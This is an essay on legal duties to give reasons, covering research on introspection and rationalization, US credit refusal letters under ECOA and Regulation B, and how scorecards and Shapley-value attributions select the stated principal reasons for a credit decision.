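# Legally Required Reasons: Real Causes, Rationalizations and AI Reasoning Traces

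## Stated reasons, real causes and why law demands reasons

A duty to give reasons is a legal rule that requires a decision maker to state why they decided as they did. US law imposes this duty on lenders who refuse credit, on federal agencies in much of their work, and on lawyers who remove people from a jury when an opponent alleges discrimination. Judges in many countries give written reasons for their rulings, and European law gives people some right to an explanation when software makes decisions about them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have given grounds for doubting that people can report how they really reached a decision, even when they try, so decision makers may be unable to supply the truth that these rules seem to demand. There is similar doubt about an AI model's *reasoning trace*, the text it produces while working towards an answer. A law that made developers produce or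 keep such traces would be most useful if readers could learn from them why the model answered as it did.

Suppose an applicant asks a bank for $15,000 to buy a car. Debts already take 42% of the applicant's monthly income, and the bank's guideline is 40%, though its loan officers often overlook a gap that small. This officer refuses the loan because the applicant lives in a district where the officer thinks many people do not pay. When the applicant asks why, the officer could give the cause, which is that the officer would have waived the guideline for the same file with a different address. The officer could instead give a justification, that the debts exceed the guideline, which is a decent ground for refusal whether or not it influenced the officer. Or the officer could give an answer that only sounds acceptable, such as that the applicant has not been in the present job long enough,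 which nobody at the bank considered but applicants rarely dispute.

A *faithful explanation* gives the actual causes of the decision and leaves out nothing that mattered much to it. Here it has to mention the address, and also the debts, because the officer would have approved the loan despite the address if the debts had been 35% of income. A letter that cites only the debts is unfaithful, even though it is true and cites a good ground. A *plausible explanation* is one that its audience finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

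A *rationalization* is a reason that did not produce a decision but was composed to make it look acceptable. A *pretext* is a reason given knowingly to hide the real one. If the officer writes "too short a time in the job" knowing that the address settled the matter, that is a pretext. But the officer may instead look back over the file, notice the recent change of job, and sincerely come to believe that it was decisive. That is still a rationalization, and the letter would be identical in both cases. An oath or a penalty for lying might discourage the pretext, but it would have no effect on an officer who believes the letter.

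### How well people know their own reasons

The classic case for thinking that sincere rationalization is common comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it directly. In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which hinted at an answer to a later question. For instance, memorizing "ocean-moon" made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such hints, the average rate of the expected answer doubled, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall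 the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

People also made the opposite error, reporting influences that had no effect. Students read a harrowing scene from a novel, either with or without a description of a baby's filthy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had made the scene more moving, but the two groups were equally moved.

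Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people usually answer a "why" question by consulting a theory about what sort of thing causes what sort of response, rather than a memory of their own mental process. When the real cause is noticeable and is the kind of thing people expect to be a cause, the theory happens to give the right answer. If they are right, this is a problem for laws that require reasons, because stated reasons will nearly always be plausible but will be faithful mainly when the real cause looks like a reason. A lender's stated reason for refusing a loan is then more likely to be faithful if the real cause was the applicant's debts than if it was a vague feeling about the applicant's district.

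They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also said that the factor they manipulated may often have been only one cause among several, so participants could have been right to say that something else mattered more. Some shoppers, they added, may have denied the effect of position just to avoid looking silly.

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) revived an objection that Smith and Miller had made in 1978. Suppose shoppers look at the stockings from left to right and follow the rule "prefer this one if it is no worse than the last". Because the stockings are identical, they will always choose the right-hand pair. On this account, position affects the order of inspection, but the shoppers are deciding on quality and are correct to say so. Newell and Shanks point out that someone who views flats from Monday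 to Thursday and takes Thursday's has not been unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. A philosopher's commentary printed with their review adds that the set-up encouraged shoppers to invent reasons, since no pair was better than another and there was no true reason to report. On this view, such a case is a poor test of self-knowledge.

The reply is a good one about stockings, but it is less reassuring about legally required reasons than it might seem. The same commentary lists hard cases, and cases where emotion influences the choice, among the poor conditions in which self-report may fail, and these are very often the decisions people contest. A more recent philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused introspection of a decision process with knowledge of what caused the process. That may well be a sound defence of introspection,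 but it does not help the refused applicant, who is asking about causes.

Choice blindness experiments avoid the objection about identical goods. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked 120 people to pick the more attractive woman's face in each of fifteen pairs of photographs. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when every later sign of suspicion was counted. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of swapped and genuine choices. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, which could not have been their reasons for the original choice. Among those who noticed nothing,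 84% believed that they would have spotted such a trick.

*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the effect with jam and tea. Tasters caught no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the switch was from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit. These are trivial choices, and Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would catch the swaps if told to watch for them. They also found a few explanations that plainly referred to the original face. But they established that a fluent, confident and detailed explanation can be wholly disconnected from the choice, and that a listener cannot tell when it is.

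The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, with each option's attributes shown in a table. The researchers used a statistical model of each person's choices to estimate how much weight the person had given to size, kitchen quality and so on, then compared those estimates with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Outside observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy did worse than the choosers, which is evidence against the idea that people merely apply common theories to themselves. Participants were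 less reliable about their overall method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

A loan officer reviewing income, debts and payment history is doing something similar to this task, so the officer's account may have some value. But the participants saw every relevant factor in a labelled column, knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and had nothing to be ashamed of. Morris and colleagues warn that in choices about people, the chooser may be motivated not to know about a social bias, or not to admit it.

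Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied that situation in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). They asked participants to assess a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some candidates were streetwise but had little schooling, and others were well educated but had little street experience. Participants adjusted the hiring criteria to fit the man, treating education as more important when he had it than when he lacked it. They did not rate his qualifications above the woman's. Each participant could thus cite a respectable criterion and believe in it. The discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to the criteria before learning the candidate's sex.

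This result deserves some caution. *Creative destruction in science* (2020), by Tierney, Hardy, Uhlmann and colleagues, revisited the work on rationalized discrimination in hiring. It used preregistered predictions to test motivated bias against three rival accounts, including that participants recognize what such studies are for. The mechanism clearly illustrates how a sincere rationalization could arise, but the choice blindness findings are firmer support for the general worry.

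### Before the decision or after it

In Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment, committing to criteria in advance changed the decision itself, which suggests that when a person composes a reason matters a good deal. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), which covers experiments in which people expect to justify their judgments to someone else.

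In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, participants read the evidence in a murder case, with the incriminating items placed either early or late. People normally give too much weight to whatever they read first. Participants who learned before reading that they would have to justify their verdict did not show this bias. Those who learned it only after reading showed the bias as strongly as people who did not expect to justify theirs, so the expectation had to come early enough to change how they took in the evidence.

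Asking people to justify a position after they have committed themselves to it tends to harm their reasoning. They produce thoughts that support what they have already said and fewer that oppose it, a pattern that Lerner and Tetlock call defensive bolstering. Even telling people in advance that they will have to justify their judgment helps only under fairly narrow conditions. The audience has to be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how the person reached the judgment, and entitled to ask. The person also must not know what the audience wants to hear, because people who know the audience's views mostly shift towards those views, which saves them the effort of thinking.

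A legal duty to give reasons does not fall clearly on either side of this line. The loan officer has known for years that every refusal requires a letter, so formally the accountability comes before the decision. But if the officer decides on impression and turns to the letter afterwards, or if a different office writes it, the benefit is probably lost. The officer also knows quite precisely which reasons a regulator will accept, and Lerner and Tetlock would expect that to produce conformity rather than careful thought. A form that makes the officer record the debt ratio, the guideline and any ground for a waiver before choosing "approve" or "refuse" seems more likely to help. Even then, an officer who weighs the file more carefully may still leave the address out of the letter, even if it affected the decision.

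### What the duties are for

Whether that omission matters depends on the duty's purpose. Lawyers usually defend reason-giving on several grounds: it helps people understand a decision, lets them contest it, deters discrimination, disciplines the decision maker, and gives a reviewing body something to review. These aims do not all require the same kind of reason.

*Giving Reasons* (1995), by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, explains the disciplining effect by noting that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. A loan officer who tells an applicant "No, because your debts exceed 40% of your income" takes on a commitment, though not an unbreakable one, to refuse the next applicant with that much debt as well. Schauer thinks this explains why much of the law does without reasons. Juries don't explain their verdicts, and the US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without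 explanation. Giving a reason commits decision makers in cases they haven't yet seen, and they may sensibly want to avoid that.

On this account, a stated reason can bind the person who gives it even if it wasn't the real cause of the decision, because the commitment attaches to the words. Suppose the officer cites the 40% guideline to cover for dislike of a district. If someone then holds the officer to the guideline for applicants from every district, the rationalization becomes a real constraint. This depends on someone comparing the decisions. Judges publish their opinions and other lawyers compare them, but a bank sends its refusal letters to separate people, none of whom sees the others' files.

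Understanding is more demanding, because it requires a faithful reason. An applicant who wants to know what to change, but is told only about their short time in the job, may wait a year, reapply with the same debts and address, and be refused again. Contesting a factual mistake also requires a faithful reason. If the bank has confused the applicant's file with that of a stranger who defaulted, the applicant cannot know there is anything to correct unless the letter mentions the default. Contesting bad reasoning is easier, because the applicant can take the stated reason at face value and argue that it is a bad one.

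Plausible but unfaithful reasons most undermine the aim of deterring discrimination, because a discriminating lender will offer a plausible reason. The duty to give reasons still deters some discrimination. A lender with no acceptable reason ready must invent one, and once it is in writing, the lender cannot easily switch to a better one when challenged. But most of the deterrent effect has to come from the prospect that someone will check the stated reason.

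Whether a reviewing court needs to know the real reason for a decision depends on the question it is deciding. An appeal court deciding whether a ruling is legally correct can rely on the best argument for it, and it hardly matters whether that argument persuaded the lower court judge. But a court deciding whether an official acted for a forbidden purpose needs to know the actual purpose, and an excellent argument written to justify the decision makes that purpose harder to discover.

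### Catching an unfaithful reason

Where faithfulness does matter, a reader needs some evidence from outside the text of the reason to establish it. This evidence can come from broadly three sources.

An investigator can run a *counterfactual test*, changing one factor while holding the rest fixed to see whether the decision changes. For the bank, that means submitting matched applications that differ only in the address and counting the refusals. Researchers have similarly tested judges by giving them case files that differ in one detail, and AI models by adding a hint to a question. The method does not depend on anyone's honesty, so it works on sincere rationalizers as well as liars. With human decision makers, however, it usually reveals a pattern across many decisions without explaining any individual one, because an officer, unlike software, cannot decide the same file twice with no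 memory of the first time. A four-to-one preference for the right-hand stockings does not settle why any particular shopper chose them.

The investigator must also suspect the right factor. Most of the influences Nisbett and Wilson expected to find had no effect, and they discovered the position effect by accident, after trying and failing to sway shoppers with the smell of the clothes.

Internal documents, such as emails, handwritten notes, drafts of the letter and instructions to staff, are another source of evidence. A note reading "bad area" in the margin of the application would refute the bank's official reason in a way that no statistics could, because it concerns this applicant and this refusal. Getting such documents normally takes a lawsuit or a regulator with the power to demand records. They are much better at exposing pretext than rationalization, because an officer who sincerely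 believes the official reason will have written the same thing in private.

The remaining possibility is to inspect the mechanism that made the decision. Nobody can usefully do this with a loan officer. Even Morris and colleagues inferred their participants' weights from 100 choices each, relying on assumptions about how people combine attributes. A simple scoring formula is easy to inspect, since anyone with access can read off how many points an applicant lost for their address. Large neural networks fall in between. Whoever holds the model can look at every number in it, but researchers can so far explain only part of what those numbers do.

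## Credit refusal letters in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974, forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that now include race, religion, sex, marital status and age. Amendments in 1976 required lenders to give specific reasons to applicants they turn down. Lawyers call the letter giving these reasons an *adverse action notice*. Lenders must also send one when they close an account, worsen a customer's terms or refuse to raise a credit limit.

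The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, reviewed the purposes of the duty in its guidance document *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The Senate committee behind the amendments thought the notice would support the ban on discrimination, and courts later reasoned that lenders who know they must explain a refusal will be less willing to discriminate. The committee also wanted to educate applicants, who could then improve their credit or correct a lender that had acted on wrong information. It expected some benefit to competition too, presumably because applicants who know why one lender refused them can look for another that is less concerned about the same problem. Apart from deterrence, these aims largely depend on the letter giving the lender's real reasons.

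### What the letter has to contain

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the CFPB now administers. A statement of reasons must be "specific" and indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the decision. A lender therefore cannot write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. Either statement would be true of almost any refusal, so the applicant would learn nothing from it.

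The CFPB's official commentary on these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, prohibits some other evasions. A lender that had enough information to decide cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason. It also cannot say only that it consulted the applicant's credit history. If it refused because of unpaid debts in that history, the letter must cite them.

*Principal reasons* are the few factors that counted most against the applicant. Under the commentary, they must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so the law requires faithful reasons, at least on paper. A lender that uses a scoring system must name every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". A lender that finds this factor embarrassing and writes "insufficient income" instead has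 broken the rule, even if the substitute sounds sensible.

A lender need not, however, explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant told only "income" does not learn how much more would have been enough.

Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. That is probably true, but following the advice can make a letter less faithful to the actual decision. If twenty factors contributed equally to a refusal, a letter naming four of them would account for a fifth of the decision. The lender could lawfully list all twenty, but that would go against the CFPB's advice.

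The regulation also comes with sample letters, which include a checklist of the reasons lenders most commonly consider and a blank space for others. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that a lender has not complied if it ticks the closest item on the list but that item was not the factor it used. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not the form's "insufficient credit references", because an applicant with excellent references from shops would misread the broader phrase.

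The form could still lead an officer to give the wrong reason. Its checklist of common reasons for refusing credit resembles the ready-made theories that, according to Nisbett and Wilson, people consult when asked to explain themselves. An officer who cannot quite recall why they refused an application will find several acceptable reasons on the list. The blank space helps only if the officer already knows that the printed reasons are wrong.

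### The separate reasons for a credit score

Many refusal letters contain a second set of reasons, which come from a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). This law governs the companies that compile records of people's borrowing and the businesses that use those records. A lender that relies on such a record, even in part, must tell the applicant which company supplied it. The sample letters in Appendix C of Regulation B also state that the company played no part in the decision and cannot explain it, and that the applicant may request a free copy of the record within 60 days and dispute any errors.

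Congress extended these disclosures in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act. Since 21 July 2011, a lender that used a credit score in the decision has had to disclose the score and information about it, as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) noted when it revised the sample letters. That information includes up to four "key factors" that lowered the score, in order of importance. The lender may add a fifth if the number of recent enquiries about the person's credit was a key factor.

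These factors explain the score, which may have had little to do with the refusal. Suppose an applicant has a middling credit score, mainly because of heavy credit card use, but the lender refuses because the applicant's income is too low for the loan. The letter then properly gives heavy card use as a key factor in the score and income as the reason for the refusal. The CFPB states in the commentary that a lender that provides only the key factors has not met its duty under ECOA. An applicant who sees both lists in one letter could easily confuse them.

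The FCRA covers more decisions than ECOA does. Employers, landlords and insurers must also give notice when they act against someone because of a consumer report, whereas only creditors must give ECOA's statement of principal reasons. For an applicant who suspects an error, the free copy of the report available under the FCRA may be more useful than the letter itself, because it is separate evidence. It can show that the record contains a stranger's default, but not whether the lender really refused because of it.

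### Two lawful ways to choose a reason

Even when a lender uses a points-based score, which should be the easiest kind of decision to explain, it has to decide which factors to call the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender awards points for each factor, adds them up and approves anyone who reaches the pass mark. The commentary does not prescribe one way of choosing the principal reasons.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods for choosing which reasons to give an applicant. In both, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with an average, and names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The average can come from applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or from everyone who applied.

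A hypothetical lender scores applicants on four factors and requires at least 100 points for approval. One factor is credit utilization, the share of a person's total credit limit that they are using, and lower utilization earns more points. An applicant scores 90, so the lender refuses the application.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Near-pass average | Gap | All-applicants average | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
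| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Credit utilization | 20 | 32 | 12 | 34 | 14 |
| Length of history | 15 | 16 | 1 | 25 | 10 |
| Income | 25 | 19 | none (6 above) | 21 | none (4 above) |
| Total | 90 | 102 | | 130 | |

The leading reason is utilization under the near-pass method, at 12 points short, and payment history under the all-applicants method, at 20 points short. Both letters would be lawful, even though the file, scorecard and decision are the same.

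The disagreement matters because it can affect what the applicant does next. Paying down cards can improve utilization within a month or two, while a late payment can stay on a US credit record for seven years. An applicant who sees "payment history" at the top of the letter may conclude that they can only wait, while one who sees "utilization" there may pay off a card and apply again.

A counterfactual test does not settle which letter is right, because the result depends on which average is used for comparison. If the applicant had the near-pass average for utilization, the total would rise to 102 and the lender would approve. With the near-pass average for payment history, the total would be only 95. By this comparison, utilization looks like the real reason. If the applicant instead had the average of all applicants on one factor, the total would be 110 for payment history, 104 for utilization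 and exactly 100 for length of history, so a change in any one of the three would have been enough for approval. Even a change in income, the strongest part of the application, would have been enough if the applicant had earned enough to gain ten more points.

The scorecard only adds points, and a point gained on one factor counts the same as a point gained on any other. It does not rank utilization above payment history for a particular applicant. The main reason for a refusal therefore depends on which other applicants the person is compared with. The near-pass method identifies what separated the applicant from people who only just succeeded, while the all-applicants method identifies where the applicant looked weakest relative to the whole pool. Both answers accurately report a feature of the calculation, so neither is a rationalization, but neither is the only faithful answer.

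For an applicant who wants to be approved next time, the near-pass comparison seems more helpful, because people just above the line are the closest successful group. A drawback of comparing with all applicants is that the stated reason can change even when the applicant and the scorecard have not. Suppose the lender starts advertising to people with poorer payment records, and the average for payment history among all applicants drops from 50 to 42. The applicant's gap on that factor shrinks from 20 points to 12, and utilization, still 14 points short, becomes the leading reason. The near-pass averages can also change, but only when the mix of people who narrowly pass changes.

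The commentary allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. The two comparisons can give different results, so lenders have considerable choice of method, but the rule seems to exclude some shortcuts. Suppose the maximum scores on the four factors are 60, 40, 30 and 50 points, and the lender names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the maximum. Payment history comes first, at 30 points below, and income second, at 25. The letter would then list income as a reason for refusal even though the applicant scored above average on it, which neither approved comparison could do.

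Listing several reasons removes much of the difficulty. A letter naming both utilization and payment history would be consistent with either method, and safer for a reader who does not know which comparison the lender made. The applicant would still not learn that 10 more points were needed, or that a moderate improvement in payment history would have supplied only half of them. Working this out requires the points, the averages and the pass mark, which Regulation B does not require lenders to disclose and which they have commercial reasons to keep private. A regulator, however, can demand these figures and check every letter by arithmetic. Reasons drawn from the next generation of scoring models cannot be checked so easily, and lenders choose them with more elaborate methods, such as Shapley values.

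### When a loan officer decides

When a person makes the decision, a regulator has no calculation to repeat. Beyond the general rule that the letter must give the principal reasons, the commentary requires only that the reasons relate to factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision".

The officer in the earlier example refused a car loan because of the applicant's address. A letter citing only the applicant's debts would accurately describe a factor the officer reviewed, but it would break the rule on principal reasons by omitting the address. A letter citing the applicant's short time in the job would be a clearer violation, but both would look like ordinary, lawful letters to an examiner.

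The test of what the officer "actually reviewed" also rules out little. An officer who has read the whole file has reviewed everything in it, so almost any unfavourable entry will qualify. Whether an entry was a real reason for the refusal depends on how much weight the officer gave it, and the findings of Morris and colleagues give more grounds for trusting an officer's account of that weight for debts and income than for an address.

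Delay adds to the problem. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, but it can leave out the reasons if it tells the applicant that they can request them. If the applicant asks within 60 days, the lender has another 30 to answer, so the officer may be writing the reasons three months after the refusal was sent. A scoring system can calculate and store its reasons when it makes the decision. An officer could similarly write them down before closing the file, but the notice rules do not require this.

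Many lenders combine software with human judgment, and the commentary sensibly requires their reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage with 104 points and an officer then refuses the loan, the letter must cite what the officer reviewed, even if the score used the same factors. If the total falls in a grey band, where the score neither approves nor refuses, and the officer then refuses, the letter must draw on both stages. Some lenders also refuse automatically for a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and they must disclose that fact. In each case, the reasons must reflect how the lender actually made the decision, so a lender cannot explain an officer's refusal with respectable numbers from a score that the applicant passed.

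Outsiders have some ways to check a human decision. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months, including information they used to evaluate it, so if the officer wrote a note about the address, it should survive. A lender can also send matched testers to its own branches, which is a counterfactual test of its staff. The regulation encourages lenders to look for discrimination this way by making the results privileged if they correct any likely violations they find. As a result, a refused applicant usually cannot obtain the results to challenge a letter.

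### How accurate and useful the letters are

In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a car-finance company had refused a man credit and told him, on a standard form, that his credit references were insufficient. A federal appeals court ruled that this explanation did not satisfy the act. The phrase suggested that he had supplied too few references, when the company was actually concerned about their quality. The letter was plausible and loosely connected to the truth, but a reader who acted on it might have collected more references of the same sort.

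In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), a car dealer decided not to pass a woman's application to any lender and did not send her a notice. Another appeals court held that the dealer owed her one, reasoning that a dealer could otherwise throw away applications from members of a minority without anyone finding out. This may be the best argument for the duty's deterrent value, because a lender who must always write something at least leaves a record of the refusal.

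In a third case, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sued the credit card company CompuCredit in 2008, alleging that it had cut customers' credit limits partly because of where they shopped, including pawn shops and night clubs. The CFPB later used this complaint to illustrate why "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason to give for cutting someone's limit. The complaint is evidence that lenders have had access to factors they might prefer to describe vaguely, but it does not establish what a typical letter leaves out.

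These cases don't show how often the letters are wrong. People sue over letters they have some reason to doubt, and a plausible but false letter raises little doubt. An examiner could estimate the error rate for a points-based system by drawing a random sample of refusals, recalculating the gaps and comparing them with the letters. For loan officers' decisions, the examiner could at best compare the letters with notes made at the time, which would rarely expose a sincere rationalization.

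An accurate letter may still be of little use. "Length of credit history" may be a faithful reason, but the applicant can do almost nothing about it except wait. Worse, in the scorecard example, an applicant who is told about payment history and raises it to the average for people who narrowly pass would still be 5 points short and be refused again. A convincing study of usefulness would follow refused applicants to see whether those who worked on the stated reasons were more likely to be approved later. Asking applicants whether they found the letter clear would only measure its plausibility.

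In May 2026, the CFPB removed the reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business lending. Those reasons would have let outsiders check whether a lender applied its criteria consistently. For example, outsiders could have seen whether a lender refused one group of owners for weak cash flow while lending to others whose cash flow was no better. The data could not have proved that any letter gave the lender's real reasons, because they would have contained only the stated ones.

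### Complex models and the present law

The CFPB issued its two circulars in response to lenders' growing use of models that their own staff could not readily explain. In the 2022 circular, it concluded that a lender that fails to give specific reasons cannot defend itself by saying that its model is too complex for it to identify them. The act applies to all credit decisions regardless of the technology used, so a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons.

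Lenders often use a second piece of software to explain the first. The CFPB noted in a footnote that these explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to confirm their accuracy, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

The 2023 circular dealt with lenders that know the real factor but describe it too loosely. The CFPB thought that if a model refused someone because of their profession, a letter citing "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because of its link to future earnings. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of their shopping may have to disclose the type of shop, its location or the goods they bought. Specific reasons matter more when the data is unusual, because an applicant who does not know that the lender looked at their shopping cannot guess what "purchasing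 history" refers to.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal had limited legal effect because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own and mostly applied rules that are still in place. ECOA still requires specific reasons, and "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is still not a sufficient reason under Regulation B. The commentary still requires the letter to describe the factors actually used, and a lender may not just tick the nearest item on the checklist. None of these texts has an exception for complicated models.

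Lenders and applicants have lost the regulator's stated view of how the rules apply to hard cases. A lender could now argue, with no circular to the contrary, that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough for a refusal based on profession, or that an unvalidated approximation of its model is good enough. A court might well reject both arguments based on the wording of the commentary. But somebody would first have to discover the discrepancy and bring the case, and the withdrawal may lead lenders to expect that the CFPB will not.

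The CFPB also amended Regulation B itself in 2026. According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued on 22 April narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It also removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable, whatever its motive, for a policy that harmed a protected group and lacked a legitimate business justification. The summary lists no change to the duty to give reasons. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office, gives the rule's effective date as 21 July 2026.

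Even so, removing the effects test makes the faithfulness of the letters more important. Under that test, an applicant could challenge a policy without proving why the lender had adopted it. If only intentional discrimination counts, the case depends on the lender's real reason, and a file full of plausible letters becomes a better defence. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a lawsuit challenging the change on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Consumer Law Center, which announced the lawsuit, represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund.

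PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records could act as proxies in lending decisions. A proxy is a factor that stands in for another, as an address may stand in for race. If a model marks an applicant down for their rental history, a letter that gives "rental history" as the reason accurately names the input, but the applicant cannot tell from it whether the factor predicts repayment or mainly tracks membership of a protected group. Finding that out takes data on many applicants. The applicant's rights also depend on how the lender obtained the record, because the FCRA requires the lender to identify the supplier when the record came in a consumer report.

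The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) based its report of the criticism on the group's own material. In a bulletin on model risk, the OCC (2026) announced that the banking agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative models and AI agents.

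Better Markets has asked for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. ECOA already entitles consumers to the explanation, whether or not the lender used AI. The audits would add more, because an auditor with access to the model could test whether the reasons in the letters match the factors that affected the score.

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, including decisions on loans, jobs, housing and insurance. The original version entitled people who received an adverse decision to a statement of the principal reasons, including how much and in what way the AI system had contributed. It also gave them a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, to appeal to a human reviewer. The state has since amended the law, and the amended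 version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

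## Software that picks the reasons for a credit model's decision

Unlike a scorecard, a machine-learning model usually has no table of points from which a lender can read the reasons for a decision. Many of these models are *gradient-boosted trees*, which add up the results of hundreds of small flowcharts, and others are neural networks. In both, the effect of one factor can depend on the others. High credit utilization might lower the score by 40 points for someone with a short credit history but have no effect for someone with a long one, so a table couldn't list a single number of points for utilization.

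The lender must still give principal reasons, and it can try to identify them with a second piece of software. *Feature attribution* methods divide a model's output among its inputs, and the lender can then name the inputs that counted most against the applicant. Researchers call the results *post-hoc* explanations because the software runs only after the model has produced a score. The software can rerun the decision on altered versions of the application, which a loan officer looking back at a file cannot do.

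There are many such methods. LIME makes small random changes to the application, records the resulting scores and fits a simple weighted sum to them. Gradient methods measure how fast the score moves as each input changes slightly. SHAP, one of the most widely used, calculates Shapley values.

### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply the idea to a credit score, start with the file of a reference person and replace its entries with the applicant's, one factor at a time. Record how much the score changes when each factor goes in. The change can depend on which factors went in earlier, so repeat the exercise in every possible order and take the average. That average is the factor's Shapley value:

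$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* factors, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out factor *j*. *v*(*S*) is the model's score for a file with the applicant's entries for the factors in *S* and the reference person's entries for the rest. The square bracket is the change in score when factor *j* is added to *S*, and the fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*.

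Shapley values are attractive because they obey four sensible rules, listed in the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026). The factors' shares add up exactly to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. Two factors that always make the same difference get equal shares, and a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing. If a model is the sum of two smaller models, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in the two. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total obeys all four rules.

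That proof takes *v*(*S*) as given, but somebody has to choose what replaces the missing entries. In practice, the software usually averages over a reference group instead of using one person. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to do this. The usual one fills the gaps with entries from the whole reference group, while the alternative uses only entries from people who match the applicant on the factors in *S*.

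The alternative can attribute part of a low score to a factor that the model doesn't use. If people who are new in their jobs tend to have high credit utilization, learning that an applicant is new in their job lowers the expected score, so the method attributes part of the low score to time in the job. A letter that cited time in the job would break the commentary's rule that reasons must describe factors actually considered or scored.

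### One applicant, different principal reasons

Suppose a model gives everyone 100 points and takes off 40 only if an applicant has both high utilization and a short credit history. The pass mark is 80. An applicant with both weaknesses scores 60, so the lender refuses.

Someone with low utilization and a long history scores 100. Replacing that person's utilization with this applicant's leaves the score at 100, and then replacing the long history with the applicant's short one lowers it to 60. In the opposite order, changing the history has no effect and changing the utilization lowers the score by 40. Averaged over the two orders, each factor lowers the score by 20.

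The result changes if the reference person also has a short history. Swapping in the applicant's history then makes no difference, and swapping in the applicant's utilization lowers the score by 40 points in either order, so the software attributes the entire drop to utilization.

| Reference person | Reference score | Utilization's share of the loss | History's share of the loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
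| Low utilization, long history | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Low utilization, short history | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| High utilization, long history | 100 | 0 | 40 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but the letter could cite both factors, utilization alone, or history alone, depending on what the applicant is compared with. The choice between the two averages that the commentary allows for scorecards can change the reasons in the same way.

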